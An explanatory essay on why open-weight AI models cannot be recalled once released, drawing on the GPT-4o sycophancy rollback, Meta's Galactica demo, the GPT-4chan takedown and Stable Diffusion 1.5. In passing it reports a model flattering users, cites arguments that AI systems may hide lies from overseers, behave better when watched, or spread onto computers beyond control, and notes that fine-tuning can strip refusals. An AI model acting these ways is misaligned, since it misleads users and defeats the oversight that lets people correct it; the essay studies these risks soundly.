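# Why withdrawal fails for open-weight and downloadable AI models

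## What does withdrawing an AI model do, and what changes once its weights are public?

An AI model of the kind behind chatbots and image generators is, in practical terms, a very long list of numbers called weights. Developers set the weights through training, in which they feed the model data and repeatedly adjust the weights until the outputs improve. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes weights as the parameters that define how a model behaves. Whoever holds the weights therefore holds the most important part of the model. Weights are stored in ordinary computer files. For example, Google's Chrome browser puts a small language model on its users' computers, and the technology site Android Authority reported that the model takes up about 4 gigabytes and arrives as a file named weights.bin.

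To run a model, software loads the weights into a computer's memory, takes in a question or an instruction, and calculates an answer. None of this requires contact with the company that trained the model, but it does require hardware, sometimes a lot of it. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Beyond Release* that Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, needs at least eight data-centre chips costing about $200,000 in total, while a small model derived from the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 can run on a personal computer. People who cannot buy the chips can rent time on them from a cloud provider.

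With a hosted model such as ChatGPT, the weights stay on servers that the developer or a contractor controls. Users send requests over the internet through an app, a web page or an API (an interface that lets other programs send requests). With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the files, often on a hosting platform such as Hugging Face, and anyone may download them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 100 experts, sets out a scale of seven levels of access, from models that outsiders cannot use at all to models whose weights, training data and code are all public and free of restrictions. Many people call any downloadable model "open source", although most such releases leave out the training data and code. Those omissions hardly matter for withdrawal, because its effect depends on whether people outside the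 company have the weights.

A developer can offer both kinds of access at once, by releasing a model's weights for download and also running a demo, a public web page where people can try the model without downloading it. Other companies can host an open-weight model too. OpenAI says on its help pages that it does not serve its open-weight gpt-oss models through ChatGPT or its API, so users run them on machines they control or use another hosting provider.

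### The self-correction argument

Withdrawal means ending the supply of a model or product. One common reassurance about AI is that developers will not keep a dangerous system in use, because they withdraw products that visibly misbehave. They have selfish reasons to do so, since an unreliable product is hard to sell and a harmful one brings lawsuits, regulators and bad press. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, lists reasons of this sort for a company to hold back a system that would seek power against its makers' wishes, and notes that a decision to recall a product can be quick. Carlsmith also quotes the researcher Ben Garfinkel, who argued that if progress is gradual, people should notice a real problem well before it becomes catastrophic, and "presumably or hopefully won't plough ahead" with systems that keep failing.

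Spelled out, the self-correction argument needs four premises:

1. Somebody notices the misbehaviour.
2. The developer decides to act.
3. The action reaches every user.
4. Users' exposure to the faulty model then ends.

Carlsmith's own doubts are mostly about whether developers will notice a fault and decide to act on it. If developers penalise a system for lying, it may learn to avoid only the lies they would detect. More capable systems may misbehave less often where people can see it. And some developers may carry on despite the faults, for profit or for fear of falling behind. These are real concerns, but they leave open what happens when a developer has seen the fault and wants to fix it. Carlsmith says that a lab that catches its system trying to open a Bitcoin wallet can simply shut it down, whereas a system that has hacked its way onto an unknown number of computers might be very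 hard to eradicate. Publishing weights also puts copies on an unknown number of computers, although in this case people make the copies with the developer's permission.

### A rollback that met every premise

The argument does describe some real events well. In April 2025 OpenAI had to undo an update to GPT-4o, a model it served in ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account.

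OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's early diagnosis was that several training changes had each looked useful alone but had combined badly. One of them rewarded the model for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up, and people tend to give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them.

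OpenAI missed the problem before launch. The standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for flattery and went ahead. It then watched early use for two days, and by Sunday the problem was clear. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a host places ahead of each conversation, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday 28 April it began a full rollback, replacing the faulty version with the earlier one for all users, which took around 24 hours. On 29 April, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman announced that free users already had the old version back and that paying users would get it later that day (The Decoder, 2025).

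The episode took about five days from first rollout to last correction. The new instructions in the Sunday patch reached users but only made the model's behaviour milder, and the fault remained until OpenAI restored the old version. OpenAI could do this because the faulty weights were on servers it controlled. Users did not have to install anything, agree to anything, or even know about the change. The rollback could not take back advice that people had already received. The case is also difficult for a theory that relies on complaints, because test users liked the faulty behaviour. Still, it is a very clear example of self-correction.

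### What a host can do, and what a downloaded copy takes away

A host can do other things besides rolling a model back. In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) sorted the possible responses to a dangerous model into five kinds: restricting particular users, capping how often people can use the model, removing capabilities or features, forbidding certain uses, and shutting the model down. They wrote their plan for models whose developer controls access, and said that these restrictions are "largely unenforceable" for open models such as Llama 2. They also advised developers to be careful with partner companies that hold a copy of the weights, because a correction works only on a model the developer still controls.

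Toh and Jain (2026) go through a similar list of a host's powers in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* and conclude that a developer loses all of them over each downloaded copy. The table sets out the main losses.

| Power | Over a hosted model | Over a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | The host can log requests and look for abuse | The developer receives no record of use unless the user shares one |
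| Limit | The host can cap requests and filter answers | The user sets the pace and can switch off any filter that came with the model |
| Patch | The host changes the model or its instructions for everyone | The developer can publish a new version, and the user may ignore it |
| Revoke | The host can block an account | The user needs no account to run the model |
| Discontinue | The host turns the model off | The developer can stop handing out new copies, and the old ones keep working |

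Just over three months after the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI released two open-weight models. It wrote in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that determined attackers could fine-tune the models (train them further) to get around their refusals, and that OpenAI would then be unable to add protections or revoke access. The company had tried such fine-tuning itself on the larger model, and judged that the result stayed below its threshold for high capability in biology, chemistry and hacking. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) contrast the GPT-4o update, which OpenAI could reverse, with the release of gpt-oss-120b, which it could not. They report that gpt-oss-120b had over 3 million monthly downloads from Hugging Face. One user may account for many of those downloads, but nobody has a list of where the copies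 went.

A developer can still monitor a model indirectly after release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) suggests methods such as watching for abuse of a comparable hosted model and checking the derivatives, or modified versions, that people post in public. A developer can also embed a fingerprint in the weights so that investigators can trace a derivative to its source, though such marks are harder to preserve once users can alter the model. These methods may reveal a type of misuse, but they don't let the developer stop a particular copy.

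When weights are public, users gain some of the control that the developer loses. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) argues that this matters for researchers because a hosted model may change between experiments, while a known version on their own machine stays fixed. Ordinary users can want a fixed version too. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, brought it back after some paying customers objected, and later set 13 February 2026 as the date for retiring it there. OpenAI (2026) said that by then only 0.1% of users were choosing it each day. With the weights on their own machines, those customers could have kept using GPT-4o without asking OpenAI, and so could anyone who preferred the flattering version from April 2025.

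### No rollback of copies, and no guarantee of updates

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues write that once weights are available for public download, there is no way to carry out "a wholesale rollback of all existing copies". They say it still helps when Hugging Face or the code-sharing site GitHub removes a model, because many casual wrongdoers will not find another copy. Motivated people still can, if somebody has stored the model or posted it elsewhere.

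The developer of an open-weight model also cannot guarantee that users will adopt an update that repairs a fault, according to the same report, whereas a host can give everyone the fix at once. Seger and colleagues (2023) made much the same point three years earlier in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*.

*When AI Models Become Dependencies* (Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of how often people replace downloaded models. It compares each release of 323 open-source projects that build on published models with the release before. The projects changed their models in 406 of 2,814 comparisons, or about 14%. That is a third as often as they changed their software libraries, the packages of ready-made code that programs rely on. When projects changed their models, they tended to add a new one and keep the old one.

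This suggests that replacement is far from automatic, even among people who maintain software. It does not show that people refuse safety fixes, because in most of those cases there may have been no fix on offer. Hobbyists or criminals may also behave differently from programmers who publish their code. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) provides similar evidence from requests to hosted open-weight models, which show older and newer versions in use side by side. A plausible reason is that a business that has tested its product with one version sees little point in testing it again with another. The data are a snapshot, so they do not show how quickly users move to newer versions.

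### Four acts that go by the name of withdrawal

The word "withdrawal" can hide all this, because people use it for acts that have very different effects on existing copies.

When a developer closes a model's web demo, as Meta did with Galactica, its language model for science, visitors can no longer use the model there. Anyone who has already downloaded the weights can keep using them, and others can still download them if the download page stays up.

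A developer or platform may delete a model's repository, the page that holds its files. This stops new downloads from that page, but anyone who has already downloaded the files keeps their copy and can upload it again.

Releasing a successor does not by itself remove the older model. A host can make the successor a replacement by switching off the older model. When the weights are public, users can choose whether to switch, and anyone who kept a copy of the older model can still use it.

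A recall would mean getting back or disabling the copies that users already hold. For an open-weight model, only a recall would do what OpenAI did with GPT-4o. A developer could close the demo, delete the repository and release a better model within an hour of learning about a fault, and every existing copy would still run as it did before. This developer has noticed the fault and decided to act, quite possibly in good faith, but the self-correction argument fails at the next premise because the action does not reach every user.

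Vendors keep some control over certain downloaded models. Chrome stores Gemini Nano on the user's own disk, but Google can still replace it. According to Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* (2025), the browser checks for a new version when it starts, downloads it in the background and swaps it in while the user keeps working. It also deletes the model when disk space runs low or when an employer's policy turns the feature off. Google can do this because it controls the program that loads the weights. A vendor in this position could carry out something close to a rollback, but it would miss computers that stay offline and any copies of the file moved out of the browser's reach.

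## What did Meta withdraw when it closed the Galactica demo?

Meta released Galactica, its language model for science, in November 2022, two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It was available as a public demo and as downloadable weights. Meta closed the demo after about two days, though headlines such as Computing's *Meta pulls Galactica language model three days after launch* gave the impression that it had withdrawn the whole model.

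### What Meta built and promised

Galactica came from the team behind Papers with Code, a website Meta bought in 2019 that links research papers to their code. *Galactica* (Taylor, Kardas and colleagues, 2022) opens by arguing that scientists cannot keep up with new research. A single preprint site was receiving 516 papers a day. Search engines only point people to documents, and the team wanted a model that could combine what the documents contain.

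Meta trained Galactica on 106 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). 83% of them came from 48 million scientific papers. Most of the rest came from code and reference works, and about 1% came from ordinary web pages. Meta also included chemical formulas and protein sequences written as text, so that the model could learn to connect a molecule with its description.

Galactica performed well for its time, scoring 68.2% on a test of scientific equations, against 49.0% for the newest version of GPT-3. Taylor and colleagues imagined it writing literature reviews, lecture notes and encyclopedia articles, and predicted that language models would be "the next interface for how humans access scientific knowledge".

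The team was more careful towards the end of the paper. The largest Galactica model scored 26% on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model gives true answers. That beat the two rival models, but the team admitted that it was still low. They also wrote that any production use would need a way to ensure the output was correct, and left this for future work.

### Two days in November

Meta opened the demo on 15 November 2022, and within hours people were posting its mistakes. Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, asked about subjects he knew and wrote that every answer was "wrong or biased but sounded right and authoritative", according to Vice's *Facebook Pulls Its New AI for Science Because It's Broken and Terrible*. Galactica also cited nonexistent papers, sometimes attributing them to real researchers. The AI critic Gary Marcus judged that 85% of a Wikipedia-style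 article about him was false, according to The Decoder's *Danger to science* (2022).

Other output was offensive or potentially dangerous. Gizmodo's *Meta AI Bot Contributed to Fake Research and Nonsense* describes a racist passage about the languages of Black people and immigrants, and a fake study on the benefits of eating crushed glass. Some testers were trying to get absurd results, such as a history of bears in space, but Black asked questions that a scientist might really ask.

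Meta had put a content filter on the demo. It blocked queries such as "racism", "AIDS" and "queer theory", which are all subjects of serious research, but it let the racist passage through.

Early on Thursday 17 November, Meta took the demo offline. Papers with Code said on Twitter that it had "paused the demo for now" and that the models were "available for researchers who want to learn more about the work" and reproduce the paper's results.

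Some accounts say the demo was online for two days and others say three, but they describe the same events and only count the days differently. CNET, in an article reprinted in World Culture Pictorial's *Meta Trained an AI on 48M Science Papers*, reported that Meta paused the demo within 48 hours of release, or two days. The total is three if the 15th, 16th and 17th are counted as separate days.

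Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, was Galactica's most prominent defender. He compared it to a car's driving assistant, which helps the driver but does not replace them. In *Meta released and quickly withdrew a demo of its Galactica language model*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng recounted LeCun's argument that people had long worried about the misuse of language models and that it largely hadn't happened. Ng also sided with the researchers. When the demo went down, LeCun tweeted that it was "no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it. Happy?"

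The reason Meta closed the demo is harder to establish than the date. The announcement did not explain it. LeCun told CNET that the team was "distraught by the vitriol on Twitter". A year later Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice-president for AI research, said that the company had acted "to make sure that people were not misled into using it", according to VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023). Ross Taylor, the Galactica paper's lead author, told the AI researcher Nathan Lambert in 2024 that he was not sure he could discuss the true reasons, but that people would be shocked to hear them (transcript in Lambert, *Interviewing Ross Taylor on LLM reasoning, Llama fine-tuning, Galactica, agents*).

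These explanations could all be partly right, but the difference between them matters for the self-correction argument. A company that closes a product to protect users is responding to the fault. If it mainly wants to stop the abuse of its staff, it is responding to how loudly people complain, and a dangerous fault may attract fewer complaints than an embarrassing one.

### Could anyone still download the weights?

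Meta published Galactica in five sizes. Meta's download page for the largest, *GALACTICA 120 B (huge)*, lists them as mini (125 million parameters, or weights), base (1.3 billion), standard (6.7 billion), large (30 billion) and huge (120 billion). *Galactica's dis-assemblage* (Chartier-Edwards, Grenier and Goujon, 2025) counts six models, but Meta's Galactica paper and the download page both list five. The weights carry a Creative Commons licence that lets people copy and adapt them for non-commercial purposes if they give credit. Meta released the software for loading them under a more permissive licence, Apache 2.0, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Model API for GALACTICA*.

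Most of the evidence suggests that Meta did not restrict the weights when it paused the demo, though some reporters thought it had. *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022) describes the models as available only to researchers "who reach out and ask". This is a natural reading of the announcement, which mentions only researchers.

The edit history of Meta's *galactica-120b* (2022) shows that the model's download page went up on Hugging Face on 16 November, the day before the pause. On 18 November a Hugging Face employee switched off the page's "inference widget", a box in which visitors could try the model without downloading it. The history gives no reason for the change, which closed a second, smaller demo. The page itself stayed up, and on 6 December a Hugging Face employee and a user called mkardas, presumably Marcin Kardas of the Galactica team, added a logo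 to it.

The team also kept working on the download software until March 2023. A user who follows its instructions, Papers with Code's *API for the GALACTICA model*, can get the model with a couple of short commands, without filling in a form or waiting for approval. A copy on GitHub of what looks like an older version of the instructions has a sentence about the demo. Papers with Code seems to have cut that sentence later and kept the download commands.

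Outsiders noticed at the time that the model was still public. The Conversation's *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge*, published later that November, reported that the demo had been disabled but the model's code was "still available for anyone to use". LeCun himself made the clearest statement in February 2023, when someone asked him why researchers had to fill in a form to get Llama, Meta's next language model. He answered that "last time we made an LLM available to everyone", meaning Galactica, people had responded with vitriol.

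However, Pineau told VentureBeat in 2023 that she still received many requests for the model, which is odd if people could simply download it. She did not explain why, but perhaps they did not know about the page or wanted permission for commercial use. Even so, the announcement is best read as describing the users Meta had in mind. The download page also names researchers as the "primary intended users", but it does not stop anyone else from downloading the model.

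Meta therefore withdrew a website. Everyone who had the weights kept them, and everyone else could still get them.

### What people did with the weights afterwards

People can still download Galactica's weights. In late July 2026, Hugging Face showed 701 downloads of the largest model over the previous month, compared with about 3 million for gpt-oss-120b. The largest Galactica is also awkward to use because its 120 billion parameters, at two bytes each, take up about 240 gigabytes.

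The smaller models are easier to handle. The Hugging Face user jacobthebanana posted a copy of the 6.7-billion-parameter model, *galactica-6.7b*, in a different file format. It takes up about 13 gigabytes, small enough for a good home computer. Meta does not control that page. Microsoft has also listed the smallest Galactica model in its Azure catalogue, as *facebook-galactica-125m*.

Some researchers have built on the weights. In 2024 Botao Yu and colleagues released OSU NLP's *LlaSMol Galactica 6.7B*, a chemistry model. Its name and the title of their paper indicate that they made it by fine-tuning the 6.7-billion-parameter Galactica on a large set of chemistry instructions paired with suitable answers. Galactica was a sensible choice because its training data included millions of compounds. Taylor told Lambert that when the model converted a chemical formula into a name, a task nobody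 had specifically trained it for, the team could see it using the right part of the molecule to produce each part of the name.

Other researchers have compared newer models with Galactica. *SciDFM* (2024) introduces a language model for science and compares it with the 6.7-billion-parameter and 30-billion-parameter versions of Galactica, among others. This is close to the work Meta said it wanted when it predicted on the download page that people would adapt the model for mathematics, biology and chemistry. Deleting the weights would have made such work harder.

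Anyone can also use the weights to bring the demo back on a small scale. As Lambert told Taylor, the models are still available and "people can spin them up and do demos on their own".

### Was closing the demo enough?

Much of the trouble with Galactica came from the way Meta presented it. Carl Bergstrom, a biologist at the University of Washington who studies how information spreads, complained that Meta had promoted the model as a place to get facts when it behaved more like autocomplete. Anyone could type a topic into the demo and get something that looked like an encyclopedia article.

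Some of the false citations may have come from the demo's temperature setting, which controls how much chance enters into the model's choice of each word. Taylor said that the team had raised it to 0.7 for the demo because the text read better, and that this made the citations less accurate. Somebody who runs the model on their own computer can lower the temperature.

Using the downloaded weights also takes more effort than visiting a website. A user has to write a little code and learn the formats for putting questions to Galactica. The download page warns that the model is "often prone to hallucination", or making things up, and advises against using it in a product without safeguards. A person who gets that far is less likely to mistake the model for a reference book.

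Critics were worried about the scientific literature as well as confused visitors. Black expected Galactica's text to slip into real scientific submissions, where reviewers would struggle to spot it and later papers would repeat its false citations. "We won't be able to stuff the text back in," he wrote. Closing the demo did little to prevent this, because anyone who wanted to produce fake papers could still use a downloaded copy, without the content filter or the warnings Meta had put on the website. On this view, Meta removed the demo, which was causing bad publicity, but left the model in circulation.

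Which view is right depends partly on how much fake science people produced with downloaded copies, and nobody seems to have measured that. It would be difficult to measure now because ChatGPT, which also made things up and was much easier to use, came out two weeks later. The Decoder had already pointed out in November that similarly powerful language models were free to download and that the predicted flood of fake news had not appeared.

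The first view seems stronger for Galactica. Its worst faults were mostly errors that a user who had been warned could check, and other models made them too. The same response would be much less adequate for a model that a few determined people could use to do serious damage, because those people are the most likely to download it.

Meta did not try to get Galactica's weights back or even to stop new downloads, and when it paused the demo it announced that the models were still available. We therefore cannot tell from this case whether an attempt to withdraw the weights would have worked. The case shows that a developer can hear about a fault within hours, act within two days, and still choose to leave the weights available.

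### What Meta's researchers said they learned

A year later, Taylor explained the release in a statement that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog (Willison, 2023). Taylor said that the Galactica team had eight people, about a tenth as many as other language-model teams, and was overstretched. He said they had released a demo "without checks" of a "base model", one without the further training that teaches a model to follow instructions. They wanted to find out what scientists would ask so that they could use the questions in later training. They had put four disclaimers about hallucination on the demo and assumed that people would take it in good faith, but Taylor wrote that they "should have known better".

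Taylor told Lambert that the team had wanted to be first, although OpenAI had far more people working on language models, and that a demo was a quick way to learn. He conceded that they probably took much more risk than they should have. But he doubted that a better model would have changed the outcome, because in 2022 many people still distrusted Meta over the 2016 US election.

Pineau's lessons were also about the launch. She told VentureBeat that Galactica was a research project and never a product, and that the gap between what people expected and what the research could deliver "was too big". Meta had not published a guide to responsible use, as it has since learned to do. If she were doing it again, she said, "we would just manage the release". She still thought it was a good model. In the week of the closure, Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, had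 similarly said that Meta should have done more serious user studies before the launch.

Meta changed how it distributed weights with Llama in February 2023. Researchers had to apply for access, and LeCun gave the reaction to Galactica as the reason. About a week later, somebody leaked the weights through a link on the message board 4chan.

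## What did Hugging Face's removal of GPT-4chan achieve?

Meta left Galactica's weights online. Hugging Face had gone further five months before Galactica's launch, when it blocked downloads of the weights for GPT-4chan, a model that imitated posts from a message board notorious for hate speech. The model's maker defended the release, so the decision to withdraw it fell to Hugging Face.

### How Yannic Kilcher built and released the model

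Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher who explains AI papers on YouTube, made GPT-4chan by fine-tuning GPT-J-6B, an open-weight language model with six billion parameters from the research group EleutherAI. He used a public dataset that Papasavva, Zannettou and colleagues (2020) had released with their paper *Raiders of the Lost Kek*. The dataset contains 134.5 million posts made between June 2016 and November 2019 on /pol/, the "politically incorrect" board of the anonymous forum 4chan. Racist, antisemitic and misogynistic posts are common there, and the model learned to continue a thread in the same style.

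Kilcher could build GPT-4chan because GPT-J's weights were public. Kathryn Cramer, a graduate student at the University of Vermont, pointed out in Vice's *AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes ‘Hate Speech Machine’* (2022) that OpenAI's GPT-3 had safeguards against building such a bot. EleutherAI had no comparable control over Kilcher's copy of GPT-J.

Kilcher then ran nine bots on /pol/ for 24 hours without telling anyone there. They posted about 15,000 times, which by his count was more than a tenth of all posts on the board that day. Some users grew suspicious because the posts all seemed to come from the Seychelles, where he had routed his internet traffic. He adjusted the bots and ran them again, and they made more than 30,000 posts in total over a few days.

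On 3 June 2022 Kilcher published a video about the experiment and put the weights on Hugging Face. According to Andrey Kurenkov in The Gradient, he also released code for running the model on a server and a website for trying it. The model's documentation warned that it was very likely to produce hate speech, and strongly recommended against real-world use without strict limits. Kilcher withheld the code for the bots, which he called "engineering-wise the hard part" in The Verge's *YouTuber trains AI bot on 4chan’s pile o’ bile* (2022).

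### From a disabled widget to a full block

Hugging Face had no content policy for a case like GPT-4chan, according to *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023). Its terms of service let it remove anything that concerned it, but gave very little detail about what it would remove.

Hugging Face first decided to keep the model. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, explained the decision on 6 June in *Decision to Post*, a thread Cramer had opened on the model's page as KCramer. Delangue called the bot experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate", but said that after much internal debate the company would leave the model up if the documentation and the video warned clearly about the model and about /pol/, and if the inference widget was off so that the model did not become easier to use.

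Delangue gave several reasons for keeping GPT-4chan available. People could learn what a model trained on 4chan posts would do, and how it compared with GPT-3. It had beaten GPT-3 and GPT-J on TruthfulQA, which Delangue thought exposed the limits of such tests. The model might also help researchers study places like 4chan, whose text sometimes ends up in other models' training data.

The last of these reasons had some merit. The documentation quoted by Boing Boing (2022) suggested comparing GPT-4chan with GPT-J to detect toxic text. Each model can calculate how likely it would be to produce a given sentence. If GPT-4chan is much more likely than GPT-J to produce a sentence, the sentence probably resembles a /pol/ post. Researchers need access to both models to make this comparison.

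The TruthfulQA result was less impressive. Kurenkov noted that on the multiple-choice version all three models did worse than random guessing, because the test is built around popular misconceptions. Fine-tuning may simply have removed some of those misconceptions from GPT-4chan and made its answers more random. Vee (2022), in *Automated Trolling*, thought Kilcher had still made a fair point about the test's weakness, but critics replied that he could have made it without releasing the weights.

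People in the thread also objected that the downloadable weights were a greater danger than the widget. One wrote that somebody with the weights could generate and spread many orders of magnitude more messages than a visitor using the widget. Several asked Hugging Face to take the model down until it could restrict access. Delangue had already said that the company was working on a way to "gate" such models "for ethical reasons". He then announced that Hugging Face had rushed the feature out and switched it on for GPT-4chan. This began gated access on the platform, which lets people download a model only after they accept its terms or get approval.

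Hugging Face could have acted earlier. Kilcher had contacted the company before the release, and its gating feature was not ready. Lewis Tunstall, who worked at Hugging Face, wrote on 8 June that the company probably should have asked Kilcher to wait.

Gating lasted a day at most. By 7 June Delangue had told Vice that Hugging Face was blocking all downloads. Vice reported no reason from him for the full block, but Tunstall gave one later in June, when the company announced that the block would stay. He wrote that staff "couldn't identify a licensing / gating mechanism" that would restrict the model to research. A host can ask people how they plan to use a model before they download it, but cannot enforce their answers once they have the files.

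Hugging Face kept the model's page and added a notice that access was disabled and that using the model to generate harmful content counted as misuse. Kilcher's Hugging Face profile still listed the page in 2025.

### The copies that remained

Accounts differ slightly on how many people got the weights before the removal. AI Business' *AI community condemns YouTuber's language model prank* reports over 1,000 users, The Next Web over 1,000 downloads, and The Gradient over 1,400 downloads. These figures are compatible, since people in Cramer's thread were already citing "over a thousand" on about 6 June, while the model was still freely available. The number of people may be smaller than the number of downloads.

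Kurenkov reported that several people had uploaded the model elsewhere and were sharing links. In KCramer's thread, a user who wanted the model for research complained that he could no longer load it. Another replied that he had copied all the files because he thought the model should be allowed. A third was glad to have got it running before the block.

Copies were still circulating when hobbyists began running language models at home. The documentation for text-generation-webui, a popular program for doing this, once included a page on GPT-4chan (*Revert changes*). According to the page, Hugging Face had shut the model down and users would have to get it elsewhere. The page also included instructions for choosing between two versions based on hardware and for copying missing files from GPT-J.

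### What harm did this model make possible?

Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and AI safety researcher, argued with Kilcher over the release. Her main concern was that anyone could download the model, though she didn't object to training a model on 4chan and testing it. Kilcher had already used it to post tens of thousands of abusive messages on a forum popular with teenagers, without their knowledge or consent, which she argued no research ethics board would have approved.

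Oakden-Rayner proposed the system that medical researchers use for sensitive data. Applicants register, describe their project and sign an agreement, and for one well-known dataset they must also pass a course in research ethics. According to The Algorithmic Bridge, she thought Hugging Face, as the model's "custodian", should share responsibility for how people used it.

Kilcher asked in response for a concrete case of harm that came from access to GPT-4chan and would not have been possible with GPT-2, GPT-J or "a simple database of swear words".

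The release should be judged by what is now usually called marginal risk, the risk it adds to what people can already do. GPT-J and the 4chan dataset were both free to download, so a person with the skill and the hardware could have made a similar model without Kilcher's help. Later events give Kilcher's point some support. After Llama leaked in 2023, far-right 4chan users built chatbots from that general-purpose model, according to GNET (2023), a research network on extremism and technology.

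Kurenkov, who had criticised Kilcher on Twitter, argued that the finished weights and the server code covered the first few steps of building a hate-speech bot. Those steps are hard for a programmer who knows little about AI. The project had taken Kilcher about three months. Kilcher admitted that the effect of releasing more information is "never exactly zero", but doubted that it was significant here. He also told Vice that the model was hard to aim at a particular target. He may have been right, but nobody seems to have tested it.

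He was also asking for evidence within days of the release. Harm from a downloaded model can take longer to appear, and an abusive post from an anonymous account does not show which model wrote it. Os Keyes, a doctoral student at the University of Washington, told Vice that the harm was obviously foreseeable and that nobody should have to wait for it to happen.

Oakden-Rayner showed that one person could use the model for abuse on a large scale, because Kilcher had already done so. She also showed that a field can restrict dangerous material without banning research on it. But she did not show that GPT-4chan was much more dangerous than the free models Kilcher named. Part of her complaint was about the bots, which had finished posting before the weights were public. Roman Ring, an engineer at DeepMind, thought the bots might have pushed somebody "over the edge", and blocking downloads could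 not help anyone they had already harmed.

The release of GPT-4chan most likely saved unskilled would-be abusers some work and skilled ones only a little. That is a reason to restrict a model that few people need, but not evidence that GPT-4chan was uniquely dangerous.

### Did the block work?

The removal failed to end access to GPT-4chan. Hugging Face acted within four days, which is quick for a company that had to build its first access control in the process, but by then there were copies it could not remove.

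The block probably did better at reducing casual use. At first, a visitor could try GPT-4chan in a browser or set it up on a rented server with a single click. After the block, that visitor had to find a copy, judge whether to trust it, and assemble the missing files, which many curious people will not bother to do. The block also came while many people were still downloading the model, so a slower response would have let more copies circulate.

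Nobody measured how much GPT-4chan was used before and after its removal, and the controversy drew attention to the model. Kilcher's video about it had 143,000 views when Kurenkov wrote about it.

The block also hindered research, though seemingly only a little. Nobody could officially reproduce Kilcher's results any more, and at least one person who said he wanted the model for research was shut out. Published studies that used GPT-4chan itself after June 2022 are hard to find, even though copies existed. Researchers interested in this kind of text can work from the posts instead. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025), for example, describes using a language model to remove the abuse from /pol/ messages while keeping the facts in them. A model fine-tuned on the cleaned text correctly answered 92% of quiz questions about those facts. It also wrote more like a person. Another model asked to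 spot machine-written replies missed 31% of its answers, compared with about 4% before the fine-tuning.

Whether the block stated a norm depends on which norm is meant, because people objected to different parts of the project. Delangue had condemned the bots but defended the model's value to research. Oakden-Rayner accepted the training but not the free access. On 21 June, Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford University circulated a statement condemning Kilcher's deployment of the model, which 360 people had signed by 5 July. Liang wrote that there are legitimate scientific reasons to train a model on toxic text, but that Kilcher's deployment had none. The statement was a clearer public judgement than the block, which Hugging Face imposed without a written rule that later uploaders could follow. The dataset also stayed public, so anyone could still repeat the training.

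People eventually made successors. frzr-labs calls its *Yotsuba*, also on Hugging Face, an improved version of GPT-4chan's concept on a newer base model. It grants access case by case, and only to researchers and safety teams whose credentials it can verify. That is close to what Oakden-Rayner had asked for, with the uploader doing the vetting. Another hobbyist released two models called GPT4chan, using posts from 4chan boards other than /pol/. The announcement, *GPT4chan Series Release*, complains that there had been no serious models of this kind for a long time after the original. The block may have discouraged people from making them, or few people may have wanted one.

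### What Hugging Face changed afterwards

Hugging Face published a content policy in August 2022. According to Gorwa and Veale, it set fairly clear rules for comments and discussions, but for models and datasets it offered only a public discussion and a request for feedback. A model like GPT-4chan would still have had no published standard to meet. In June 2023, the company stopped treating models and datasets separately from comments and discussions, and listed the kinds of content it would restrict, including content that promotes hate speech or harasses people. It also said it would consider where a model came from, how its developers handled it and how people had used it. Kilcher's bots would have counted against GPT-4chan from the start under the last of these criteria.

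The GPT-4chan case led Hugging Face to introduce its gating feature sooner, and uploaders went on to use it widely for other models. They could require people to accept a licence and share their contact details before downloading. When Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, Hugging Face opened the files only to people whose email addresses were on a list from Meta.

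## Why do replaced and deleted image models stay in use?

GPT-4chan had no official successor, so anyone who wanted such a model had to look for an old copy. Users of Stable Diffusion, a family of open-weight models that generate pictures from text, had newer versions to move to. Version 1.5 came out in October 2022, and a successor followed within weeks. The official page for 1.5 disappeared in August 2024, but more than a year later a copy of the model was still getting over two million downloads a month.

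### A release that Stability AI tried to stop

Robin Rombach of LMU Munich and Patrick Esser of Runway, a company that makes AI video tools, developed Stable Diffusion, and the start-up Stability AI paid for computing power. Stability AI introduced the model to the public in August 2022, and users expected it to release version 1.5 as well. But Runway published 1.5 first, on its own Hugging Face page.

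Stability AI, which regarded the release as a leak of its intellectual property, asked Hugging Face to take the model down. julien-c, a Hugging Face staff member, recorded the request in *Legal issue(s)*, a public thread on the model's page. Hugging Face was still waiting for a formal legal request and did not know what Stability AI and Runway had agreed, so it marked the page as disputed and asked both companies to explain in the thread. Runway's chief executive replied that there had been no breach, and thanked Stability AI "for the compute donation to retrain the original model". Stability AI then withdrew its request, and Hugging Face closed the thread.

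At least one commenter joked about downloading the model while reading the argument, so even a successful takedown would probably have left copies behind.

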